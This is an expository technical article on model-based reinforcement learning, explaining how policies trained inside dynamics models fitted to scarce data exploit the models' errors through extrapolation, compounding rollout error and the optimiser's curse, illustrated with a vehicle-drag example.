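# How policies exploit errors in dynamics models learned from scarce data

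## Training a policy inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment. Many agents learn by trial and error in the environment itself. A model-based agent instead learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and the agent's action, and does most of its practising inside that model. When data are scarce, the model is wrong in many places, and in some of them its predictions are too favourable. An optimiser that searches for high predicted reward tends to settle on behaviour that exploits these errors, so it scores well in the model but performs badly in the real environment.

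### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ drawn from a distribution $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent also receives a reward $r(s, a)$. The tuple $(s, a, r, s')$ is called a transition. For a car on a straight road, the state might be its position and speed, the action the throttle setting, and the reward the distance covered minus a penalty for fuel use. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history.

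A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, and a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37. Researchers working with simulated robots often drop the discount and add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. Either way, designers judge a policy by its expected return $J(\pi)$, the average return over starting states and any randomness in the environment and the policy. The expected return depends on the transition function as well as the policy. Under a model's transitions, the same policy has a different expected return, $\hat{J}(\pi)$, which may be higher or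 lower than $J(\pi)$.

A value function gives the expected return from a particular point onward: $V^\pi(s)$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ from state $s$ when the agent first takes action $a$. An algorithm could estimate these by playing every episode to its end and adding up. Most use a shortcut, bootstrapping, which updates one value estimate from another:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

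where $a'$ is the action the policy takes in $s'$. News of a distant reward then travels backwards one step per update. Errors travel by the same road. If the estimate at $s'$ is 10 too high, the update makes the estimate at $s$ too high by $10\gamma$, and so on back along the trajectory. When $s'$ comes from a learned model there is a further hazard, since the algorithm may be looking up the value of a state that the real environment would never have produced.

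### The loop

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, set out the plain form of the method, which they call "vanilla" model-based reinforcement learning:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the transitions to a dataset $D$.
2. Fit a dynamics model $\hat{f}$ to everything in $D$.
3. Improve the policy on rollouts, trajectories generated by the model, until its predicted return stops rising.
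4. Go back to step 1, unless the policy already performs well in the real environment.

Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning. The training program adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise the one-step prediction loss, the average squared distance between the state that followed and the state that the model predicted:

$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \in D} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat{f}_\phi(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2 .$$

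In practice, the neural network predicts the change in state, which the program adds to the old state, so the network doesn't have to learn to copy its input. The loss is an average over the transitions in $D$, which come from the parts of the state space that earlier policies visited. A model can therefore have a loss close to zero and still make arbitrarily wrong predictions elsewhere. Kurutach and colleagues held out a third of their data to check the fit, as is standard, but this doesn't test the model elsewhere because the held-out data come from the same parts of the state space as the rest. They also tried a multi-step prediction loss, but it did not significantly improve the policies.

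For step 3 the program takes a starting state, lets the policy choose an action, asks the model for the next state, and feeds that prediction back in as the next input. The quantity that the optimiser raises is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \hat{f}_\phi(s_t, a_t),$$

which is the definition of the true expected return with $\hat{f}$ in place of the real dynamics. Kurutach and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. Where the agent must learn the reward too, the optimiser has a second set of errors to work on.

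In most of these experiments, each round of the loop gathered 3,000 real time steps, while a single policy update used a batch of 50,000 imagined ones. The optimiser receives no signal during the imagined steps if $\hat{J}$ and $J$ diverge. In one test with a simulated swimming robot and a single model, the predicted return rose during step 3 while the real return fell.

The loop is decades old. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) traces the use of a model as a source of synthetic training data to Dyna, an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, mid-1990s) describes much the same steps for industrial control. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran the loop only once for a video game, recording 10,000 episodes of random play, fitting a model to them and training the agent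 inside it. They recommend repeated rounds for harder tasks, because an agent acting at random never sees most of a difficult environment.

"World model" was then a fairly narrow term, and in reinforcement learning it often still means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. In the survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how the term has since spread to general-purpose simulators, including large video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and NVIDIA's Cosmos. A policy that trains inside one of these systems is still in step 3.

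### Why anyone takes the risk

Training a policy inside a learned model can greatly reduce the real experience it needs. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) point out in *PILCO* that methods needing hundreds or thousands of trials are of little use on cheap robots that soon wear out. Their system, which learns a model that keeps track of its uncertainty, needed 17.5 seconds of experience on a physical cart to learn to swing up a pendulum and balance it. On simulated robots, Kurutach and colleagues matched the best model-free methods, which learn a policy without any model of the environment, using about a hundredth of the data. Janner reports that the saving is often tenfold. All of these figures come from methods with some built-in protection against model error, so they show how much data a model can save once exploitation is under control. They are not evidence that the vanilla loop would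 do as well.

A less obvious advantage of a learned model is that it can generate experience from the current policy, starting at any state. Stored data come from an earlier policy, so an algorithm that reuses them to evaluate the current one has to deal with the mismatch. Janner describes using a model as trading the error from out-of-date behaviour for the error of the model. Whether this helps depends on how well the model predicts the states that new policies reach.

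In the online setting, the agent keeps collecting data as it learns, as in the loop above. Offline reinforcement learning removes step 4. The algorithm receives a fixed dataset, produced by a possibly unknown behaviour policy, and must return a policy without further interaction with the environment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as cases where new data are costly, slow or dangerous to gather but old records may be plentiful.

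The terminology can be confusing. An off-policy algorithm can learn from data that another policy collected, but it usually keeps collecting more, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Sergey Levine and colleagues, warns that many such algorithms cannot learn effectively without new data. "Batch reinforcement learning" often means offline reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the phrase because it can also mean learning in successive batches, with new data collected in between.

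Whether training is online or offline makes a large difference to model exploitation. Suppose the model predicts a high reward in a region the data do not cover, and the policy goes there. Online, the next round of data collection takes the agent to that region, the reward fails to appear, and the new transitions correct the model. Offline training collects no new data, so the mistake remains in the finished policy. The drawback of the online remedy is that the agent has to carry out the mistaken policy to discover the mistake. This is a nuisance in simulation, but Schneider was thinking of physical plant, where some states are catastrophic and the operator has to avoid them during learning as well as after it. His typical case is a production line whose cautious operators have generated plenty of data, all of it from a small part of the line's operating range.

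### Ignorance and chance

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random or because data are scarce. Uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric, and more data do not remove it. The next coin toss cannot be predicted from past ones, however many there are. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called epistemic, and more data from the relevant region reduce it. Deisenroth and Rasmussen illustrate epistemic uncertainty with several smooth curves that all pass through the same few points. The curves are close together near the points and diverge elsewhere. A learner that keeps only one of them makes arbitrary predictions far from the data, with no indication that they are arbitrary.

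Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, divide a network's total uncertainty into these two parts. For an ensemble, that is, several models trained on the same data from different random starting points, the division is simple arithmetic. Let model $k$ of $K$ predict a quantity with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The variance of the pooled prediction is then

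$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{ignorance}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. If two models put a car's next speed at 10 and 14 metres per second, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5, and most of it is ignorance. The labels hold only so far as each $\sigma_k^2$ captures the real randomness and the spread of the models reflects what the data leave open. Models that share a mistake agree with one another, and the second term is then small in a place where it ought to be large.

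Policies exploit model errors that come from epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to a lack of data. When the odds of a gamble are known, its expected return already accounts for the risk, so a policy that takes it gains nothing from the model's errors. Schneider argued early on that estimating a learned function's uncertainty where there are no data matters at least as much as interpolating well where there are many.

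### The walking tasks and D4RL

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a few simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper is a single hopping leg, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Walker2d is a two-legged walker. All three move in a two-dimensional plane. Other robots used are Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid. The state consists mostly of joint angles and velocities, the actions drive the joints, and the reward is mainly forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. In the version of HalfCheetah that Kurutach and colleagues used, the reward at each step is the forward velocity minus 0.05 times the squared magnitude of the action.

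In these experiments, the MuJoCo simulator stands in for the real world. The learned model approximates MuJoCo, and a policy's "real return" is its return in MuJoCo. This makes it easy to measure the gap between predicted and real return, which would be difficult on a hospital ward.

For the offline setting the common yardstick is a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled. For each of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d it offers several datasets, which differ in the policy that produced them:

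- random: the actions of a policy with random initial parameters;
- medium: a million steps from a policy whose training stopped partway;
- medium-replay: everything that the training run recorded on its way to the medium level;
- medium-expert: expert data and weaker data in equal parts.

These differences affect exploitation because they determine how much of the space of states and actions the data cover. A medium dataset contains many steps from one policy behaving in much the same way, so it can be large but still cover little of that space. Medium-replay also includes steps from early in training, when the policy performed poorly, so a model can learn from it what happens when the robot moves badly.

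Raw returns differ greatly between robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}} .$$

A score of 0 matches the average return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches that of an expert. For the walking tasks, the expert is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. Scores can exceed 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 for the random agent and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores about 51.

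Researchers have often tuned their algorithms' settings by testing policies in the simulator, which an offline user could not do. Fu and colleagues warn that this leads to over-optimistic expectations, and they set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final test. They also note that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth. A method that confuses this randomness with uncertainty caused by scarce data may therefore do well on the benchmark but poorly in fields such as medicine or finance.

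### The names of the failure

The older name for this problem is model bias. Deisenroth and Rasmussen use it for the assumption, built into most model-based methods, that the learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. They trace the problem to three 1997 works, by Schneider, by Schaal, and by Atkeson and Santamaría (*A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Schneider does not use the phrase, but he gives a clear early example. He fitted a model to 50 data points from a cart with a pole balanced on it, then computed the best policy as if the model were correct. The policy moved the cart safely over 12 units but dropped the pole on longer trips, because the best path according to the model went through pole angles and speeds far from any in the data. A cautious variant that accounted for the model's uncertainty covered 17 units with the same data.

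Descriptions of the problem became more pointed when the models were neural networks. Kurutach and colleagues write that the policy "tends to exploit regions" with too little data, and they treat "model bias" as an earlier name for the same problem. Ha and Schmidhuber have a section on "cheating" the world model. Their agent had to dodge fireballs, and in early experiments it learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish with certain movements. They called the policy adversarial and the model exploitable. By 2019, when Janner, Fu and colleagues wrote *When to Trust Your Model*, the problem was called "model exploitation", and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites both works for the term.

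Janner uses "model bias" for the error from replacing the real dynamics with a learned model, whether or not any policy benefits from it. Exploitation also requires an optimiser. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability by rank. A model is exploitable if some policy $\pi$ ranks above another policy $\pi'$ in the model but below it in the real environment. Under this definition, a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is harmless, because the best policy in the model is still the best in the real environment. Exploitation more usually means that a policy gains predicted return that it does not get in reality. The size of this gap is easier to measure than a change in rank, because it only requires running the policy in both the model and the real environment.

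## How a model fitted to little data goes wrong

A policy can exploit a model only where the model is wrong, and a dynamics model learned from scarce data can go wrong in three ways. It can fit the noise in its training data (overfitting). It can make bad predictions for states and actions the data do not cover (extrapolation error). Its errors can also grow during a rollout, as each prediction becomes the next input (compounding error). Loss on held-out data, the usual check on a fitted model, detects only overfitting.

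### Errors inside the support

Suppose an engineer measures the air drag on a vehicle at ten speeds with a slightly noisy instrument. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, so it can pass through all ten readings exactly, noise included, but it will often swing widely between them. The engineer can detect this by taking ten new readings over the same range of speeds, because the curve's error is zero on the old readings and large on the new ones. The engineer can then choose a simpler curve, stop training earlier or take more readings.

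*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard bound on the model's error for a state and action that occur together $n$ times in the data. With high probability, the estimated distribution of the next state is within $c/\sqrt{n}$ of the true one, for some constant $c$, so four times as many visits halve the bound. The formula gives no bound at $n = 0$, and Ni and colleagues treat the fitted model as undefined there.

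Some error remains even when the data contain no noise. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the network can only approximate a curve with flat pieces. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of this kind on the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly by putting the kinks in the fitted curve in better places, since their number only rose from 10 to 12.

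The number of linear pieces a network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the pieces must be about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ wide along every axis, so the network needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ of them in $d$ dimensions. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10 pieces with one input and ten billion with ten. A million transitions can therefore be scarce data for a robot with a dozen joint angles and velocities, unless its movements stay in a small part of that space.

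Regularisation, which penalises complicated fits, has the same limit as held-out data: as Kurutach and colleagues point out, it helps only inside the support.

### A vehicle with air drag

A small example shows how good a model can look on its data and how wrong it can be elsewhere. Let a vehicle's speed change from one time step to the next according to

$$v' = v + a - 0.1v^2,$$

where $a$ is the throttle, between 0 and 1, and the last term is air drag. At full throttle the vehicle speeds up until the drag cancels the throttle, at $v = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

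The learner does not know this law. It has noise-free records of transitions that start at speeds between 0 and 1, evenly spread, and it fits a straight line to the drag. Least squares gives $0.1v - 0.0167$, so the learned model is

$$\hat{v}' = 0.9v + a + 0.0167.$$

The line's error on the recorded speeds is at most 0.017, and its root-mean-square error is under 0.008. If the learner holds out a third of the records, the error on that third is about the same, so there is no sign of overfitting. The model is also useful at low speeds. With the throttle at 0.05, it predicts a steady speed of 0.67, and the true steady speed is 0.71.

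At full throttle the model predicts a steady speed of 10.2, more than three times the true one. The real drag at that speed would be about 10, but the model predicts 1. Adding a million more transitions from the same range of speeds would produce the same line, but a single transition at speed 3 would reveal the error, because the drag there is 0.9 and the line gives 0.28.

### Coverage and quantity

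The difference between a model's error on its data and its error for a particular policy has a simple form. Let $d_D(s,a)$ be the share of the data at state $s$ and action $a$, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, and let $\ell(s,a)$ be the model's one-step error. Training lowers the average of $\ell$ under $d_D$, but the policy meets its average under $d_\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by $d_D$ connects the two:

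$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell] = \sum_{s,a} d_D(s,a)\, \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\, \ell(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{d_\pi}{d_D}.$$

So the error under the policy is the error on the data with each pair reweighted by $w$. In continuous spaces, densities replace the shares.

Suppose one transition in a thousand comes from states where a robot is off balance, and the model's error is 1 there and 0.01 everywhere else. The average error on the data is 0.011. A policy that spends half its time off balance has an average error of 0.505, because the weight on those states is 0.5/0.001 = 500. This weight grows without limit as the states become rarer in the data. Where there are no data, $d_D$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The identity then fails, because reweighting the recorded errors cannot account for errors in states that were never recorded. This happens in the drag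 example, where a vehicle that starts from rest at full throttle reaches speed 1.9 after two steps and never returns to the recorded range.

When the weights are finite, the error under the policy is at most the largest weight times the average error on the data. More transitions from the same source can reduce the average error but do not change the weights. Lowering them requires data from other places. Ni and colleagues give the extreme example of a choice between two slot machines where every record comes from the first, so the records contain no information about the second, however many there are.

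### What models predict far from their data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the average loss over some distribution of inputs outside the support of the training data, so the error depends on which distribution is chosen. For a dynamics model, the relevant distribution is over the states and actions that the policy reaches outside that support. There are no data there to correct the model, so its predictions depend mostly on the kind of function the learner fitted.

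ReLU networks extrapolate linearly because, far enough out in any direction, each unit stays either on or off, and the output is then a sum of linear terms. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions just outside that range accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They proved the result for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, where the slope approaches a constant at a rate of $1/t$ with distance $t$ from the origin, and saw the same behaviour in experiments with other depths and widths. Such networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data surround the origin in all directions, but they fail on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

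Air drag is quadratic, so a ReLU network would get it wrong too. If it fitted the drag almost perfectly up to speed 1, it would keep its slope of 0.2 beyond that speed and predict a drag of about $0.2v - 0.1$. Its steady speed at full throttle would be 5.5, which is better than 10.2 but still far above 3.2.

The kind of error depends on the network's units. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with three kinds of network and tested them between −6 and 6. The ReLU network continued roughly along the line $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, stayed closest to the curve within the tested range, but it also becomes linear farther out. At $x = 200$, a GELU network predicted about 1,100 instead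 of 40,000.

Networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with inputs progressively less like the training data. The predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs mostly lie outside those directions, so their signal fades from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms determine the output. There are exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network.

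Whether a constant prediction is safe depends on its value. In one of their experiments, a model predicted the reward for naming the object in an image: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, naming any particular class earns −3.5, so the agent abstained more often on strange images. A dynamics model that drifted to a constant would not encourage caution in this way. It would predict something like the average change in its training data, such as an ordinary step for a robot in the middle of a fall. With the drag fixed at its training average of 0.033, the model would predict that the vehicle at full throttle gains almost one unit of speed per step indefinitely.

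Rocha and colleagues explain that some networks settle rather than diverge because their outputs or internal values are limited. Classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many large networks contain normalisation layers that keep their internal values within a range. A network without normalisation that predicts unbounded quantities from a few inputs has neither limit, so it diverges. Plain dynamics models for simulated robots are more like this kind of network, but Kang and colleagues did not test any. Rocha and colleagues consider drift to a constant more dangerous than divergence in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

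Gaussian processes give a prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen used them in their pendulum experiments. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs vary together. After observing values $y$ at inputs $X$, and taking the prior mean to be zero, the learner predicts at a new input $x_*$ a mean and variance of

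$$\mu(x_*) = k(x_*, X)\,K^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k(x_*, X)\,K^{-1}k(X, x_*),$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, plus any measurement noise. With the most common kernels, $k(x_*, X)$ falls to zero as $x_*$ moves away from the data. The mean then returns to the prior mean, and the variance grows until it reaches the prior variance. For the vehicle, a prior mean of zero amounts to no drag at all, so the mean prediction is even more optimistic than the straight line. The large variance is the warning, and it helps only if the algorithm that trains the policy uses it. Kurutach and colleagues add that Gaussian processes have mostly been limited to problems with few dimensions.

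Whether predictions return to the prior depends on the kernel. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) builds on the result that an infinitely wide network, averaged over its random starting weights, predicts the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. For plain ReLU networks, that kernel grows with the size of the input, and the paper proves that for some datasets the predictions grow without limit. Adding a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread, keeps the kernel bounded, and therefore the predictions too. Finite networks behaved the same way in tests on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Bounded predictions can still be inaccurate, as they were on the straight line, where the network with layer normalisation levelled off while the plain network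 correctly continued the line.

Ni and colleagues added layer normalisation to a dynamics model for the walking robots. This limits the predicted change in state at each step to $\sqrt{m}\,\lVert W \rVert$, where $m$ is the number of features in the last hidden layer and $W$ holds the output weights, so $H$ steps can move the state by at most $H$ times that amount. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps without the normalisation but stayed bounded with it.

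### How errors grow along a rollout

A rollout repeats the model's errors and also passes them on. Let $s_h$ be the real state after $h$ steps, $\hat{s}_h$ the predicted one, and $\delta_h$ the distance between them, with the same actions in both. Let $e$ be the largest one-step error of the model $\hat{f}$ against the real dynamics $f$. Let $L$ be the model's sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can multiply a difference between two input states. (Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant.) Adding and subtracting the model's prediction from the real state gives

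$$\delta_{h+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat{f}(\hat{s}_h, a_h) - \hat{f}(s_h, a_h) \rVert}_{\text{old error, passed on}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat{f}(s_h, a_h) - f(s_h, a_h) \rVert}_{\text{new error}} \le L\,\delta_h + e.$$

Both start from the same state, so $\delta_0 = 0$, and applying the inequality $H$ times gives a geometric series:

$$\delta_H \le e\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

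or simply $eH$ when $L = 1$. This is the short proof in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), and *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term $L^H \delta_0$ for rollouts that start from a slightly wrong state. The sensitivity matters a great deal. With a one-step error of 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.5 for $L = 1$ and about 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. For $L = 0.9$ it never reaches 0.1, however long the rollout.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for random environments, measuring error by how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution of states into the real one. They also show that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's. They then bound the error in values, as does the older simulation lemma, which relates one-step error to the return. The bound on states is tight for deterministic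 linear models, so the actual error can be as large as the bound allows.

The linear drag model shows how extrapolation and compounding combine. At each step it multiplies any difference in speed by 0.9, so old errors shrink and the total error can't exceed ten times the largest one-step error. If the one-step error had stayed at 0.017, the rollout would never have been off by more than 0.17. But at the vehicle's real steady speed the one-step error is 0.70, and ten times that is 7.0, the gap between the predicted steady speed of 10.2 and the real one of 3.2. Extrapolation made the one-step error 42 times larger, and compounding multiplied the result by ten. From rest at full throttle, the error in predicted speed grows from 0.03 after two steps to 1.1 after five and 3.5 after ten.

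The formula therefore assumes a value of $e$ that holds everywhere the trajectory goes, which scarce data cannot supply. It also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy that responds to the state will choose different actions in the model and in the real environment once the two diverge, so $L$ must then describe the model and the policy together.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, similarly split small errors into an inherited part and a new part. Each step multiplies the existing error by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the current one, and adds a new one-step error. Ordinary training and validation control only the one-step error, and developers rarely examine the Jacobian. If the network outputs the next state directly, nothing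 keeps the Jacobian small, and errors tend to grow geometrically. If it outputs a rate of change, a numerical integrator multiplies that rate by a short time step and adds the result to the current state. The Jacobian then stays close to the identity matrix, and errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

In a test of 29 models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, the models were stable partly because they smoothed away fine detail that the real equation contains. The linear analysis also has a limited range. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), a linear reconstruction of this kind left more of the rollout error unexplained as the horizon grew.

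Training cannot always reduce the sensitivity. Nearby trajectories separate in a chaotic system, so an accurate model must separate them too. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives the minimum sensitivity as $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$, where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms, $\lambda$ is the rate of separation and $\Delta t$ is the time step. Fine-tuning on whole rollouts reduced the rollout error over the lengths used in training but increased the one-step error.

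Another option is to train a model to predict many steps ahead at once, which avoids chaining predictions. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares the two approaches mathematically. In strongly stable systems, the error of a one-step model applied repeatedly falls faster with more data than the error of a direct multi-step model. The direct model can have much less bias when the model cannot represent the real system, for example when a straight line is fitted to quadratic drag.

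### Measured errors

Since the formula is an upper bound, real errors may grow more slowly. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables, using 100 trajectories for training and 100 for testing. They varied the systems' eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance dies away or grows. In stable systems, the rollout error soon leveled off. In unstable systems, it diverged so fast that they could not plot it.

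Other factors had less effect on how fast the error grew. More noise in the system raised the error without making it grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to as many as 81 made little difference, provided the dynamics did not become stronger at the same time. Predicting the change in state, or using an ensemble, improved accuracy on some simulated robots but not on others, and no ranking of models held across all the robots. With flight data from a 27-gram quadrotor, a model trained on records at a lower control frequency was more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time.

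Lambert and colleagues warn that predictions are usually useless for control by the time their errors level off. Because their test trajectories came from the same controllers as the training data, the experiments isolate compounding error. A policy that went outside the training data would add extrapolation error. The one-step errors show signs of this, since they fell along the simulated robots' trajectories as the controllers brought the robots to their targets. In the linear systems, one-step errors did not rise where the data were thinner, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that networks can extrapolate linear functions.

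Accuracy over a few steps is a poor guide to accuracy over many. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, gave four kinds of world model 10 real steps and had them predict the next 90. On a task with a rotating object, a model that learns rates of change had the lowest mean squared error, about 0.0000001, and the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a model-based agent, had the highest, 0.08. But in tests over increasing horizons, the first model's errors started low and then grew exponentially. It was also the worst of the four on the video game Pong, where the state can change abruptly.

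*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares planning with three checkpoints of a world model whose one-step errors span a sevenfold range. Over short horizons, the more accurate checkpoints planned better. Over a long horizon, with a budget of 50 steps, the least accurate checkpoint succeeded in 54% of attempts and the most accurate in 12%, and both of the more accurate checkpoints did worse than random actions. The checkpoints also differed in how much history they took as input, so accuracy may not be the cause. Even so, selecting the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error on held-out data would have picked the worst of the three planners at the long horizon.

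## How policy optimisation finds the model's errors

A model learned from scarce data overestimates the return of some policies and underestimates the return of others. If an engineer chose a policy without using the model, the direction of the error would be a matter of chance. An optimiser selects for high predicted return, so it favours policies whose return the model overestimates.

### Choosing the highest estimate

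Write the predicted return of a policy as its real return plus an error, $\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$. Suppose that for every policy the error averages zero over the datasets that the learner might have collected. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest predicted return and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest real return. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi})] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{J}(\pi^*)] \;=\; J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J(\hat{\pi})].$$

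The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher prediction than $\hat{\pi}$. The equality holds because the error for $\pi^*$ averages zero, and the last inequality holds because no policy truly performs better than $\pi^*$. So the selected policy earns less on average than its prediction whenever the errors can affect the choice, even though the model is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved this for decisions in general, such as choosing between investments by their estimated value. The shortfall comes from the selection, so checking each estimate for bias would not reveal it.

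The size of the effect depends on how many candidates there are and how much their errors vary. If all the policies are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three predictions is 0.85 too high on average. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates and about 4.9 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in candidates raises the average error of the highest prediction by only about half.

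Real differences between the candidates reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose errors have the same normal distribution. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. A policy optimiser spends much of its time comparing policies that differ only slightly, where the reduction is small.

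Policies evaluated in the same learned model also share its errors, so a thousand similar policies are equivalent to far fewer independent draws. More importantly, the errors in their predicted returns differ in size. Suppose that 1,000 candidates have the same real return, but 990 stay close to the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten leave the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best prediction among the 990 is about 0.3 too high, and the best among the ten is about 3.1 too high. The optimiser selects one of the ten more than 99% of the time. Searching for high predicted return therefore favours policies that go where there is little data.

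### The vehicle at full throttle

The drag example shows the result of a full optimisation. The reward at each step is $v - 5a$, the vehicle's speed minus a penalty for fuel use, and we score each constant throttle by the reward at its steady speed. The real steady speed is $\sqrt{10a}$, so the real reward is $\sqrt{10a} - 5a$. This is highest at $a = 0.1$, where the speed is 1 and the reward is 0.5.

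The learned model predicts a steady speed of $10a + 0.167$, which gives a predicted reward of $5a + 0.167$. This reward increases over the whole throttle range, so the optimiser selects full throttle, $a = 1$. At this setting, the model predicts a reward of 5.17, but the vehicle earns −1.84.

| Throttle | Real steady speed | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
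| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 3.67 | −0.85 |
| 1.0 | 3.16 | 5.17 | −1.84 |

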